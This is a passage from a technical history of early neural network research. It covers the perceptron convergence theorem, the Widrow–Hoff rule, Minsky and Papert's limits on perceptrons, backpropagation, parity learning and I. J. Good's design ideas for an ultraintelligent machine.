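| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the fourth round the unit gets all four cases right, so the weights stop changing. Training took five corrections. The threshold went up and down, so some corrections partly undid earlier ones, but the weights on x₁ and x₂ only rose.

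Rosenblatt also analysed a procedure that changes the weights after every stimulus, whether or not the response was right. This procedure can fail on a problem that error correction solves easily. Suppose stimulus A should produce +1 and stimulus B should produce −1. Each activates its own association unit, and both activate a third. If A appears ten times for every appearance of B, then after eleven presentations the shared unit's weight is 10 − 1 = 9, and the weight of B's own unit is −1. B now produces a sum of 8 and the wrong response, and further training at the same ratio increases the error. Rosenblatt expected the same problem in teaching a perceptron to tell E from X if the letters appeared as often as they do in English. Under error correction, A changes the weights only when the perceptron gets it wrong.

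### The convergence theorem

In 1962 Rosenblatt gave a proof that if some set of weights classifies every stimulus correctly, the error-correction rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The result holds for any starting weights and any order of stimuli, as long as every stimulus keeps recurring. He credited several colleagues, including H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph and Harry Kesten, with improving his first version of the proof.

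If all the weights start at 0 and each correction changes the active ones by 1, the number of corrections N satisfies

N ≤ nM/α.

Here n is the number of stimuli and M is the largest number of association units that any one stimulus activates. α measures how well the association units separate the two classes; a small α means the classes are hard to separate.

The proof works by estimating the sum of the squares of the weights, L, in two ways.

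1. L cannot grow too quickly. A correction happens only when the response unit's sum has the wrong sign or is zero. Moving the active weights by 1 towards the required response therefore moves that sum towards zero at first, and this part of the change cannot increase L. The steps themselves add at most 1 to L for each active weight, so L grows by at most M per correction and L ≤ MN.
2. L cannot stay too small, because corrections cannot cancel each other out. Take any set of weights that solves the problem, multiply each one by the perceptron's present weight on the same connection, and add up the products. Every correction increases this total. From the existence of a solution, Rosenblatt showed that L is at least αN²/n. He defined α as the smallest value L can have for any mixture of corrections, one amount per stimulus, whose squares add up to 1.

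Together these give αN²/n ≤ MN, which is the bound above. Since N² eventually outgrows N, the corrections must stop.

In the OR example, n is 4, M is 3 if the always-on input counts as a unit, and α is 2 − √3, or about 0.27. The rule therefore makes at most 44 corrections, and in the example it made five. Rosenblatt warned that the bound is generally a poor estimate of the actual number.

The theorem applies only when a solution exists. For exclusive-or, which no single threshold unit can compute, corrections for the four cases can cancel exactly, so α is 0 and there is no bound. A perceptron with more association units may have a solution to this problem, but Rosenblatt proved that whenever there are more stimuli than association units, some classification has no solution. Joseph and Louise Hay set an upper limit on the number of classifications that have one. By the counting formula now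 in use, a perceptron with 20 association units can produce at most half of the possible divisions of 40 stimuli into two classes, and only about two in a million of the divisions of 80.

The tasks that interested Rosenblatt were not random divisions, so these fractions may be too pessimistic for them. But the theorem gave no way to tell in advance whether a given perceptron could learn a given task, and Rosenblatt's list of unsolved problems included the probability that a solution exists. The theorem also covers only the stimuli used in training, and a perceptron that classifies all of those correctly can still misclassify a new one.

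### The Widrow–Hoff rule

In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, electrical engineers at Stanford University, published a different rule for training a threshold unit. They compared the required output with the weighted sum itself, before the threshold turns it into one of two answers. If d is the required value, +1 or −1, and s is the weighted sum, each weight changes by

Δw = η(d − s)x,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This is the direction of change that reduces the squared error, (d − s)², most quickly.

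Suppose both inputs are 1, the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and the required value is +1. The sum is 0.4, which has the right sign, so Rosenblatt's rule would not change the weights. The Widrow–Hoff rule would still correct the error of 0.6. With η = 0.25, each weight rises by 0.15, the new sum is 0.7, and the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09.

Which rule is better depends on the problem. When no set of weights classifies every case correctly, Rosenblatt's rule keeps changing the weights indefinitely, while the Widrow–Hoff rule with small steps settles close to the weights with the lowest average squared error. When such a set exists, Rosenblatt's rule finds one, but the weights with the lowest average squared error may still misclassify some cases. Adjusting weights along the slope of an error later became the basis of backpropagation in networks with several layers.

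### What perceptrons could recognise

At the first public demonstration, in July 1958, an IBM 704 simulated a perceptron because the Mark I was not ready. The demonstrators fed it cards with squares marked on either the left or the right side. According to *The New York Times*, it did not distinguish between the two for the first fifty trials, then began to respond to them differently.

A harder standard task was to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using 40 stimuli with bars in various positions. This is difficult for a perceptron that generalises by overlap because, if the bars run the full length of the retina, a horizontal bar shares some cells with every vertical bar but none with a horizontal bar in a distant row. The perceptron has to learn from examples throughout the retina.

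Rosenblatt distinguished between recognising a stimulus that covers much the same retinal cells as one seen in training and recognising the same shape elsewhere on the retina. He called the second ability "pure generalization" if the new stimulus covered none of the old cells, and found that a three-layer perceptron essentially lacked this ability. After learning to recognise squares on the left of its retina, it would have to learn them again on the right.

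Rosenblatt judged that three-layer perceptrons recognised large letters on a plain background with reasonable efficiency, although they might need long training on many examples of each letter. Noise and damage to the network did little harm. But a scene with several familiar objects easily confused the perceptrons, because they could not respond to one object at a time.

### Training the association layer

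The connections from the retina to the association units were random, and most of Rosenblatt's perceptrons never changed them. A network that could adapt them to its task might need fewer units. But the error-correction rule requires the correct output for each unit it trains. The trainer knows the correct output for a response unit but not which association units should have been active, which is another instance of the credit assignment problem.

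Rosenblatt required any solution to use only local information. The correction to an association unit could depend on its own activity and incoming signals, the weights of its outgoing connections, and the errors of the units those connections lead to. He proved that no deterministic rule of this kind is certain to work. In his example, two sensory units connect to two association units, which connect to two response units. The first sensory unit should turn on only the first response unit, and the second should turn on only the second.

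If all the weights start out equal, the two association units receive the same signals and contribute equally to any error, so any fixed local rule gives them the same correction. The two units therefore remain identical, as do the two responses, and the rule cannot reach a solution even though one exists.

Rosenblatt broke the tie by chance. His "back-propagating error correction procedure" assigns an error to each response unit in the usual way and then works backwards:

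1. If an association unit is active and is pushing a response unit in the wrong direction, the procedure marks it, with probability P₁, as one to turn off.
2. If it is inactive and its signal would have helped correct the error, the procedure marks it, with probability P₂, as one to turn on.
3. If it is inactive and would not have helped, the procedure still marks it as one to turn on, but with a smaller probability, P₃. This keeps units from dropping out permanently when they might be useful for another stimulus.
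4. The ordinary error-correction rule then changes the marked unit's connections from the retina.

When an association unit connects to several response units, the procedure adds up the marks. Rosenblatt proved that this finds a solution with probability 1 if one exists and the weights to the response units are bounded. This result is much weaker than the convergence theorem because it gives no useful limit on how long finding a solution takes. He noted that changing every weight at random would also succeed eventually if the weights were bounded.

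Carl Kesler used a computer to test the procedure on distinguishing horizontal from vertical bars. In one set of experiments, he averaged the results of 20 perceptrons, each with 50 association units. Each association unit had a threshold of 50 and ten connections from the retina with starting weights of 10, so at first any five active inputs would turn it on. When P₁, P₂ and P₃ were large and the threshold was low, learning was slower than with fixed connections because the association units kept changing before the response unit could learn to use them. Kesler therefore let the procedure change the connections from the retina only when adjusting the response unit's weights had failed to correct the error.

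He also tried perceptrons with only 20 association units. With fixed connections, many perceptrons this small would have had no solution for 40 stimuli, and perceptrons with 50 connections per association unit did worse than those with four. When Kesler set P₁, P₂ and P₃ to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 and let the connections change, the perceptrons with 50 connections per unit overtook the others during training runs of up to 500 stimuli. Rosenblatt's explanation was that training could select useful connections from the 50 and reduce the rest to zero. Training the connections made little difference when there were only four to choose from.

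These experiments showed that training a second layer of connections could help, at least in very small networks. They did not produce an efficient training method, and in 1962 Rosenblatt still listed finding one as a problem for future work.

### The claims of 1958

*The New York Times* reported after the July demonstration that the Navy, which funded the research, expected its machine to be able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". By then, a simulated perceptron had learned to tell left from right. The theory did not explain how a perceptron could reproduce itself, and one that did would not necessarily make a better machine.

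Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and said their coverage was one reason other scientists distrusted his work. He also blamed the lack of mathematical rigour in his early reports and a misunderstanding of his purpose. He wrote that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". In the laboratory's magazine *Research Trends*, he said that the machine had come out of a search for the physical basis of human experience and intelligence. He thought this subject was about as well understood as physics had been before Newton.

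Both Rosenblatt and the newspapers contributed to the excitement. In 1958 he wrote that people were about to see the birth of a machine that could perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings without any human training or control. He was far more cautious in his 1962 book, where he wrote that "perception" in a broader sense might be within reach of later models, but that a great deal of basic knowledge was missing. He thought the likeliest applications were reading machines, the recognition of clearly separated spoken words and very limited picture recognition.

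### "Spontaneous improvement"

Rosenblatt made his strongest claim about self-improvement at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in 1958. Copeland and Proudfoot quote him as saying that only one earlier machine had been capable of "spontaneous improvement (as opposed to learning under the tutelage of an experimenter)". This was W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, which changed its own settings until it became stable. Stafford Beer, a British management scientist, replied that the claim was exaggerated and that everyone present must have heard of Albert Uttley's work. Uttley had been writing about learning networks based on probability since at least 1954. Rosenblatt later credited him as one of those who had developed the position on which the perceptron was based.

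"Spontaneous" meant training without a teacher. The perceptron gives a response and then strengthens the connections that produced it, whether the response was right or wrong. Because similar stimuli activate many of the same association units, a response to one stimulus tends to spread to others like it. In a favourable case, the perceptron ends up giving opposite responses to two groups of similar stimuli, and so sorts them without being told the classes.

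Rosenblatt's later analysis weakened the claim, finding that three-layer perceptrons trained in this way failed to reach a useful final state except in unusual conditions. Results improved when he added a fourth layer, or connections among the association units, together with rules for changing these extra connections. Real objects usually stay in view for a while and move, so a shape in one position often follows the same shape in a nearby position. After the added connections had recorded such sequences, a response learned for a shape in one place could transfer to the same shape elsewhere, without a trainer having to define similarity. Kesten (1963), in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, continued the mathematical analysis of these systems for random sequences in which the chance of each stimulus depends only on the one before it.

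This kind of learning needs no teacher, but it is still parameter adjustment, because the perceptron changes its weights but not the rule that adjusts them.

Rosenblatt suggested one way earlier learning might speed up later learning. A trainer could give a perceptron with adjustable association units several tasks involving one type of picture, such as line drawings, and then a new task involving the same type. Rosenblatt expected it to learn the new task faster than a randomly connected perceptron would, because its association units had already adapted to such pictures. He reported no experiment testing this. If he was right, learning would improve the perceptron's ability to learn, as recursive self-improvement requires, but only for familiar kinds of material, and the learning rule itself would not change.

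### The obstacles Rosenblatt saw in 1962

By 1962 Rosenblatt had found that a three-layer perceptron, with suitable delays in its connections, could in principle learn to reproduce the behaviour of any machine with a finite number of states, including a digital computer. But it would have to learn the correct output for every possible program and set of data separately, without learning the computer's logic. If the trainer left out one program, the perceptron would probably fail on it. To play checkers, it would need to learn the right move in every conceivable position, whereas a person can learn the rules.

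Rosenblatt therefore judged that the difference between perceptrons and animals lay mainly in how efficiently they learned. He listed five deficiencies of the three-layer perceptron:

- It might need to be excessively large.
- Learning might take too long.
- It might depend too much on an outside teacher.
- It generalised poorly to new stimuli.
- It could not adequately separate the important parts of a complex scene.

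Rosenblatt attributed the size problem largely to the perceptron's inability to separate a stimulus into parts. A perceptron that adds a million digits must distinguish 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ sequences if it treats the whole sequence as one stimulus. A system that takes the digits one at a time and keeps a running total needs only about 10⁸ states, for 10⁷ possible totals and ten possible next digits. Similarly, a sentence is easier to recognise after it has been divided into words. Rosenblatt blamed the long learning times on poor generalisation, since a perceptron that generalised well would need only a few examples of each class.

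Another difficulty was that error correction needed a teacher, someone or something outside the network that knew the right response to every training stimulus. The teacher could be a human, but Rosenblatt observed that a teacher built into the machine would amount to a little man inside who already knew the answers. He considered a teacher that only signals that something is wrong, after which the perceptron changes its active weights in a random direction. This method was much slower, but he proved that it would also reach a solution with probability 1 if the perceptron had a finite number of possible weight settings and could reach a solution from its starting point.

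Hardware limited the size of the perceptrons Rosenblatt could test. He called the Mark I's motor-driven potentiometers and patch panel "intolerable solutions for very large systems". Builders needed a cheap component that could store an adjustable weight and a cheap way to wire thousands of units together. Groups at Aeronutronic and Stanford Research Institute were developing magnetic components to store weights, and one at Cornell was trying an electrochemical device. Rosenblatt, however, expected the lasting solution to come from microelectronics. Simulation avoided the wiring, but some of his studies already strained computers such as the IBM 704 and 7090.

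Rosenblatt thought that networks with four layers or with connections among the association units could largely overcome the first four deficiencies. He had only partial remedies for the fifth. Feedback connections from the response units allowed a perceptron to attend to one familiar object in a complex scene, but he had no satisfactory general way to separate an object from its background, or to recognise a relation such as one shape being inside another. A simple perceptron could learn such a relation only by memorising every case. He called these two problems "the most baffling impediments" to progress towards abstract thought, and wrote that they would have to wait for new ideas.

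## Minsky and Papert's objections to learning networks, 1961–1969

Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, had worked on learning networks but, unlike Rosenblatt, came to doubt that they would lead to intelligence. In 1961 he argued that learning by reward breaks down on long tasks because one signal has to cover too many decisions. He then worked with Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who came to MIT in 1963, on what perceptrons can compute. They proved that a perceptron cannot compute some simple properties of a picture unless individual units take input from a large part of it.

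### One result for many decisions

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) described what he called the credit-assignment problem. In a long game such as chess, a player makes a vast number of internal decisions and at the end finds out only whether it won. Minsky asked how a machine could divide the credit for a win among, say, a million decisions. He quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" held enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. If the three results are equally likely, the outcome of a whole game conveys about 1.6 bits.

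The simplest method gives each decision a millionth of the credit. Minsky accepted that this can work if the decisions contribute more or less independently. A good decision then occurs slightly more often in winning games, and over many games the rewards add up in its favour. But if a million decisions matter equally, it takes roughly a million games for the effect of any one to stand out from the chance effects of the others.

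If the value of one decision depends on another, the method can fail completely. Suppose a player makes two choices, each either bold or cautious, and wins only if exactly one of them is bold. A player who chooses at random wins half the time whether the first choice is bold or cautious, and the same is true of the second choice. The average reward for each choice on its own therefore does not show how to win.

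Minsky thought that many people working on random neural nets did not see how urgent the problem was. He agreed with Newell that the machine should break a task into subgoals and be rewarded for achieving each one. He also wanted trainers to set problems in a graded sequence, so that the machine could solve each new problem by combining methods it had learned earlier. He described a machine that learns which signals usually come with a reward and then uses those signals to reward itself, though he warned that its values might drift. These remedies add information that the final result lacks, but someone has to choose good subgoals or a good sequence of problems. Minsky was not convinced that gradual, statistical learning should be central to models of intelligence. He expected an intelligent machine to learn something definite from a single experience more often.

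### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The game with two choices is exclusive-or in another form, and a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or with any weights. To prove this, suppose that some weights w₁ and w₂ and some threshold θ did work. They would have to meet four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
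| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ < 2θ. No values of w₁, w₂ and θ satisfy both, so no training method can find a solution.

*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) gives a longer argument that also works for larger problems. The paper applies it to the opposite function, which is 1 when the two inputs are equal, but the same argument works for exclusive-or. Swapping the two inputs doesn't change the required output, so if one pair of weights solves the problem, the reversed pair does too, and so does the average of the two pairs, in which both weights have the same value, γ. The weighted sum minus the threshold is then γn − θ, where n is the number of inputs that are on. For exclusive-or, this must be negative when n is 0, zero or positive when n is 1,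 and negative again when n is 2, which is impossible because the graph of γn − θ is a straight line and cannot rise and then fall.

### The order of a perceptron

A perceptron can avoid this limit because it has association units between the picture and the response unit. If one association unit fires only when both inputs are on, it contributes the product x₁x₂, and the sum

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture each association unit has to see. They allowed a unit to compute any function whatever of the cells it sees. The order of a property is then the smallest number k for which some perceptron can recognise the property without any unit seeing more than k cells. Exclusive-or has order 2.

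Several properties of pictures have a low order. Having more than 50 cells on is a property of order 1, since the response unit only has to count the cells that are on. Having exactly M cells on is a property of order 2. If each cell has a weight of 2M − 1 and each pair a weight of −2, a picture with n cells on gives a total of 2Mn − n², which reaches M² only when n equals M. Convexity has order at most 3, because a unit can check three cells to see whether the midpoint between two cells of the shape lies outside it.

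Combining two easy properties can produce a very hard one. In a picture with three separate regions, A, B and C, the property "A has more cells on than C" has order 1, and so does "B has more cells on than C". Minsky and Papert proved that the order of the combined property, that both are true, grows without limit as the regions get larger.

### Parity

The parity problem is to decide whether an odd number of cells are on. With two cells, this is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity equals the number of cells, so at least one association unit must take input from every cell.

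Their proof extends the averaging argument. Rearranging the cells does not change parity, so averaging any solution over all rearrangements gives another solution. If no unit sees more than k cells, the averaged total is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. This total must be positive when n is odd and zero or negative when n is even, so it switches N times as n goes from 0 to N, the number of cells. A polynomial of degree k can switch at most k times, so k must be at least N.

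For three cells, the following perceptron computes parity with units that each test whether all the cells in some group are on:

| Cells on | Single cells, weight 1 | Pairs, weight −2 | All three, weight 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 4 | 1 |

Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron with units of this kind needs one for every possible group of cells, which means 7 units for three cells and 1,048,575 for 20. The weights must also grow exponentially. If the totals for odd and even pictures must differ by at least 1, the weights for groups of j cells must average at least 2^(j−1) in magnitude. The largest weight is 4 for three cells, as in the table, but at least 524,288 for 20 cells and about 10¹²⁰ for the 400 cells of the Mark I.

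This rules out learning in practice, since a rule that changes a weight by 1 at a time needs at least as many corrections as the weight's final size. Minsky and Papert also calculated that the weights would need twice as much memory as a list of all the pictures with an even number of cells on. A computer that reads the cells one at a time can do the same task with one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it finds a cell that is on.

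### Connectedness

A figure is connected if one can travel between any two of its cells through cells of the figure that share an edge. Minsky and Papert first considered perceptrons whose units each receive input from only a small patch of the picture. They compared four versions of a figure that differ at two widely separated places. The original is disconnected, either change alone connects it, and both together disconnect it again. Because no unit covers both places, each change adds a fixed amount to the perceptron's weighted sum, whether or not the other is present. To classify all four versions correctly, the perceptron would have to compute the exclusive-or of the two changes. It cannot, because if each change alone raises the sum above the threshold, both together raise it further.

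Units that see cells scattered anywhere in the picture can do better, but the order still has to grow with the picture. For a small case, take seven rows of four cells. Rows 1, 3, 5 and 7 are completely on, and the figure is connected only if each of rows 2, 4 and 6 has at least one cell on to join its neighbours. Two such figures are:

| Cells on in rows 2, 4 and 6 | Total cells on in these rows | Pairs in the same row | Pairs in different rows | Connected? |
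|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 and 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | yes |
| 3, 3 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 | no |

If a perceptron of order 2 could recognise connectedness in such pictures, averaging would turn it into one with three weights: one for single cells, one for pairs in the same row and one for pairs in different rows. But the two figures have the same three counts, so they give the same total, and the perceptron must misclassify one of them. Connectedness therefore has an order of at least 3 in a picture of only 28 cells.

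The general proof uses m joining rows of 4m² cells each and shows that the order is at least m. For example, a picture of 21 rows of 400 cells requires an order of at least 10. In a note added just before publication, Minsky and Papert reported the stronger result that the order grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of cells.

Minsky and Papert also gave a short program that tests whether a figure is connected by following its edges one step at a time. The program has to store only two positions, which takes little more than 40 bits for a picture of about a million cells. They concluded that connectedness is serial by nature, and that adding up many simple tests made in parallel is a poor way to detect it.

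### What they proved and what they conjectured

These theorems limit what a perceptron with one trainable layer can do if each of its units is connected to only part of the picture. They do not rule out neural networks that compute parity, and Minsky and Papert themselves described one. It was based on machines that the physicist Augusto Gamba had built, in which one layer of threshold units feeds another threshold unit. Every inner unit is connected to all the cells. The first fires if at least one cell is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1. With three cells on, the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with two it is 1 − 1 = 0. A picture of 400 cells needs 400 inner units and no weight larger than 1 in size. A perceptron of high order can therefore work with relatively few units and small weights if the units are well chosen.

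Minsky and Papert nevertheless said they were quite certain that such two-layer machines could not recognise the deeper geometric properties at a reasonable size. They conjectured that, for connectedness, the number of inner units would have to approach the number of closed curves one can draw in the picture. They had no proof, because their averaging method did not work on the inner weights. They also admitted they did not understand these machines very well.

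Minsky and Papert (1969) developed the theorems further in *Perceptrons*, but added little about deeper networks. In a famous passage, they described "our intuitive judgement that the extension [to many layers] is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such networks.

The judgement covered both what deeper networks could compute and whether they could learn it. Depth greatly increases what a network can compute. A network with enough layers can run a serial program, including the one that follows the edges of a figure, by carrying out one step in each layer. But it also needs the right weights, and in 1969 nobody, including Rosenblatt, had an efficient method of training several layers.

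### The dispute over funding

Many later accounts credit or blame *Perceptrons* for ending American research on neural networks by turning funding agencies against it. Olazaran examined this story in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and interviewed many of the people involved.

Research funding was one of the motives for the book. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and that this was when he and Papert tried to work out the theory. Papert (1988) acknowledged some hostility behind the research, and said that part of their drive came from seeing funds and energy wasted on misleading attempts to apply networks to practical problems. Minsky had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that many of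 the book's arguments had hurt the field by the mid-1960s, years before the book came out in 1969.

But the decline had other causes, and much of it came before the book. The Stanford Research Institute's neural network project lost its funding in 1966, and its researchers moved to robotics. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had trouble with its larger networks and turned to adaptive filters and antennas, where its learning rule worked well. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, said Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book came out. Denicoff's office could offer around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt never got money on that scale because he did not promise large practical benefits. Marshall Yovits, who had managed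 the navy's support for Rosenblatt, recalled that researchers were losing interest and that the technology for a large machine did not yet exist.

*Perceptrons* was published in 1969, so it cannot have caused a project to lose its funding in 1966. Earlier versions of its arguments may have contributed, but the interviews, which rely on memories more than twenty years old, do not separate their influence from that of disappointing results. The book could still have made it harder for the field to recover. Olazaran describes it as the last push in a crisis that was already serious by 1965 or 1966. Rosenblatt, the researcher with the most reason to reply, died in a boating accident in 1971.

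In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argued that the success of symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, led to the familiar belief that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end. The belief took hold as symbolic AI gained institutions and money. His account fits the theorems, which left the question of deeper networks open. Widrow told Olazaran that the proofs were largely irrelevant to the more sophisticated networks Widrow's group was using. This was a fair reply to the theorems, but neither Widrow's group nor the others had found a satisfactory way to train networks with several layers.

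### How backpropagation assigns credit

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986 after others had found versions of it, provided such a method. It replaces the sudden jump of a threshold unit with a smooth curve from 0 to 1, so that a slight change in any weight makes a slight change in the output. For each example, it then works as follows:

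1. The network computes its output, y, and the procedure compares it with the required output, d.
2. The output unit's error signal is (d − y) times the slope of its curve at the present sum.
3. Each unit in the layer below receives the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. It adds these up and multiplies the total by the slope of its own curve. The procedure repeats this step for every earlier layer.
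4. Each weight changes by η × (error signal of the receiving unit) × (signal on the connection), where η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the output unit's error signal is 0.1, and two inner units feed it with weights of 2 and −1. Both inner units have an output of 0.6, where the usual curve has a slope of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Their error signals are 0.24 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.048 and 0.24 × (−1) × 0.1 = −0.024. The first unit should therefore become more active for this example, and the second should become less active, with a correction half as large. Rosenblatt's threshold units had no slope for calculating these signals. He had also used random corrections to break the tie between identical units, but starting the weights at slightly different random values avoids the tie.

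A single backward pass gives each of a million weights its own correction, which largely solves the credit assignment problem within a network. Unlike Rosenblatt's theorem for one layer, the procedure does not guarantee that training will reach a solution. It also does not fully solve Minsky's problem of the long game, because the result of a game is not a smooth function of the moves, and so the procedure cannot pass an error directly back from the result to a particular move. The machine still has to play many games or estimate along the way how well it is doing.

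### Learning parity by gradient descent

Gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps along the slopes that backpropagation calculates, still has great difficulty with parity when the answer depends on many inputs. In the usual modern version of the problem, the learner sees random strings of d binary digits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. The learner has to find that subset.

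*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains a theorem about methods that rely only on averages over many examples. To learn arbitrary parities, such a method must either measure exponentially many averages or measure them with exponentially fine precision. As in the game with two choices, an almost correct guess looks no better than a wild one, because a guess that includes one position too many, or leaves one out, agrees with the labels exactly half the time. If the labels contain no errors, a different kind of method can find the subset in polynomial time by treating each example as an equation in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 and solving the equations.

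A network may therefore be able to represent parity easily without being able to learn it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers a tree that computes the parity of n inputs using n − 1 small components, each computing the exclusive-or of two inputs. The paper proves that false minima of a certain kind do not obstruct the tree's training. Even so, gradient descent cannot learn parities in general in a polynomial number of steps. Minsky had suspected something similar in 1961, when he wrote that in really difficult problems false peaks usually matter less than the lack of any sign of progress.

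Gradient descent does learn parities that depend on only a few positions. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes Barak and colleagues' finding that training gradually strengthens the relevant inputs over a long period when the network's visible performance hardly improves. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) compares ways to shorten this delay in two-layer networks, using parities over hidden subsets of 2 positions out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50.

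Learning becomes much harder as the subset grows. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theory predicts that methods based on averages need about d^(k−1) examples or more to learn a subset of k positions, where d is the total number of positions. Researchers have conjectured that ordinary networks need a similar number of training steps, and have proved it under some assumptions. Ignoring constant factors, with 100 positions this is 10⁴ for a subset of three and 10¹⁸ for a subset of ten. The same paper shows that revealing one position of a three-position parity leaves a two-position problem, which takes only about d examples. With 100 positions, that is about 100 examples instead of about 10,000. This supports Minsky's argument for rewarding subgoals, at least in tasks where someone can supply the intermediate answers.

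## Good's neural network for an ultraintelligent machine, 1962–1965

While Minsky was losing confidence in learning networks, I. J. Good came to expect that one would form the core of the first machine more intelligent than any person. He knew that such networks had achieved little. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, he said that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and that it was hard to find out from the publications what perceptrons had actually done.

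In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the printed version of that lecture, Good described two ways to design an intelligent machine: analyse an intelligent activity and write a program for it, or imitate the brain, which might succeed even if nobody understood why the brain works. He guessed that an efficient machine would eventually combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the networks would do the rest. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good still said only that programming might not be enough and that a machine might need a structure like the brain's.

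Good developed the design most fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, including the design of machines. He thought the first one was likely to need "a very large artificial neural net", working closely with an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system. He gave no blueprint and did not apologize for speculating so early.

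### Speed against numbers

Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980. A neuron needs roughly a millisecond to recover after firing, so it can fire at most about a thousand times a second, and the computer would be about a million times faster. But the human cortex has about five billion neurons working at the same time. A computer that dealt with one neuron per pulse would still be about 5,000 times too slow to keep up with a cortex firing at its maximum rate. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, and a computer that needed a pulse for each synapse would be millions of times too slow. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating at once.

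Good was not certain that the machine would need to be highly parallel. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain must use some of its activity to make up for their failures. A machine with reliable components might therefore need far fewer operations than the brain performs, and Good thought it "just possible" that a less parallel machine would be enough. But he considered it very wasteful to build a machine in which most components are idle at any moment.

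Good's other reason for favouring a parallel machine was the way people remember. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. A computer of the 1960s could already store that many, but searching them at one per millisecond would take nearly three hours, whereas a person often remembers a fact at once. Good inferred that the brain tries many memories in parallel, like someone calling out to a theatre audience for a doctor instead of asking each person in turn.

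He also cited Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of why a few words are very common and most are rare. The explanation requires the effort of finding the r-th most common word to grow roughly in proportion to log r, so the 10,000th word takes four times as much effort as the tenth. In a search down a list, it would take a thousand times as much. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a serial computer can also search a sorted list in logarithmic time, finding one of 30,000 alphabetized words in about 15 steps. But such a search requires the exact word, while a person can often recall a name from a few loosely related clues.

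### Thirty thousand words

To make the problem of recall definite, Good considered a machine with a vocabulary of 30,000 words. After receiving several words, it has to find the word most strongly associated with all of them. The number of pairs of words is

30,000 × 29,999 ÷ 2 = 449,985,000,

or about 450 million. Good thought that an ordinary computer could hardly keep the strength of every pair immediately accessible. It could keep a list for each word, containing only the words with an appreciable association, and compare the lists for the words it had just received. Many lists would be long, however, and comparing them would be slow.

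Good preferred to spread each word over many neurons and to use each neuron for many words. He cited Lashley's argument that every memory involves millions of neurons and that each neuron takes part in many memories. A network with one neuron per word would need about 900 million fibres, one from every word to every other, to form any association quickly. This would be expensive, and few of the fibres would be in use at any one time.

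To estimate how many neurons a word should have, he borrowed a method of indexing library cards called Zatocoding. Each card has N places where a clerk can punch a hole, and every index term has its own random set of v places. To record m terms, the clerk punches all their sets on the same card, even where they overlap. A single term leaves a given place unpunched with probability 1 − v/N, so all m terms leave it unpunched with probability (1 − v/N)ᵐ. A card can carry the greatest variety of patterns when about half its places have holes. Setting the probability to one half gives

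v = (1 − 2^(−1/m))N.

For m = 20, 2^(−1/20) is about 0.966, so v is about 0.034N. Each word should therefore have about a thirtieth of the neurons, which is about 170 million in the human cortex.

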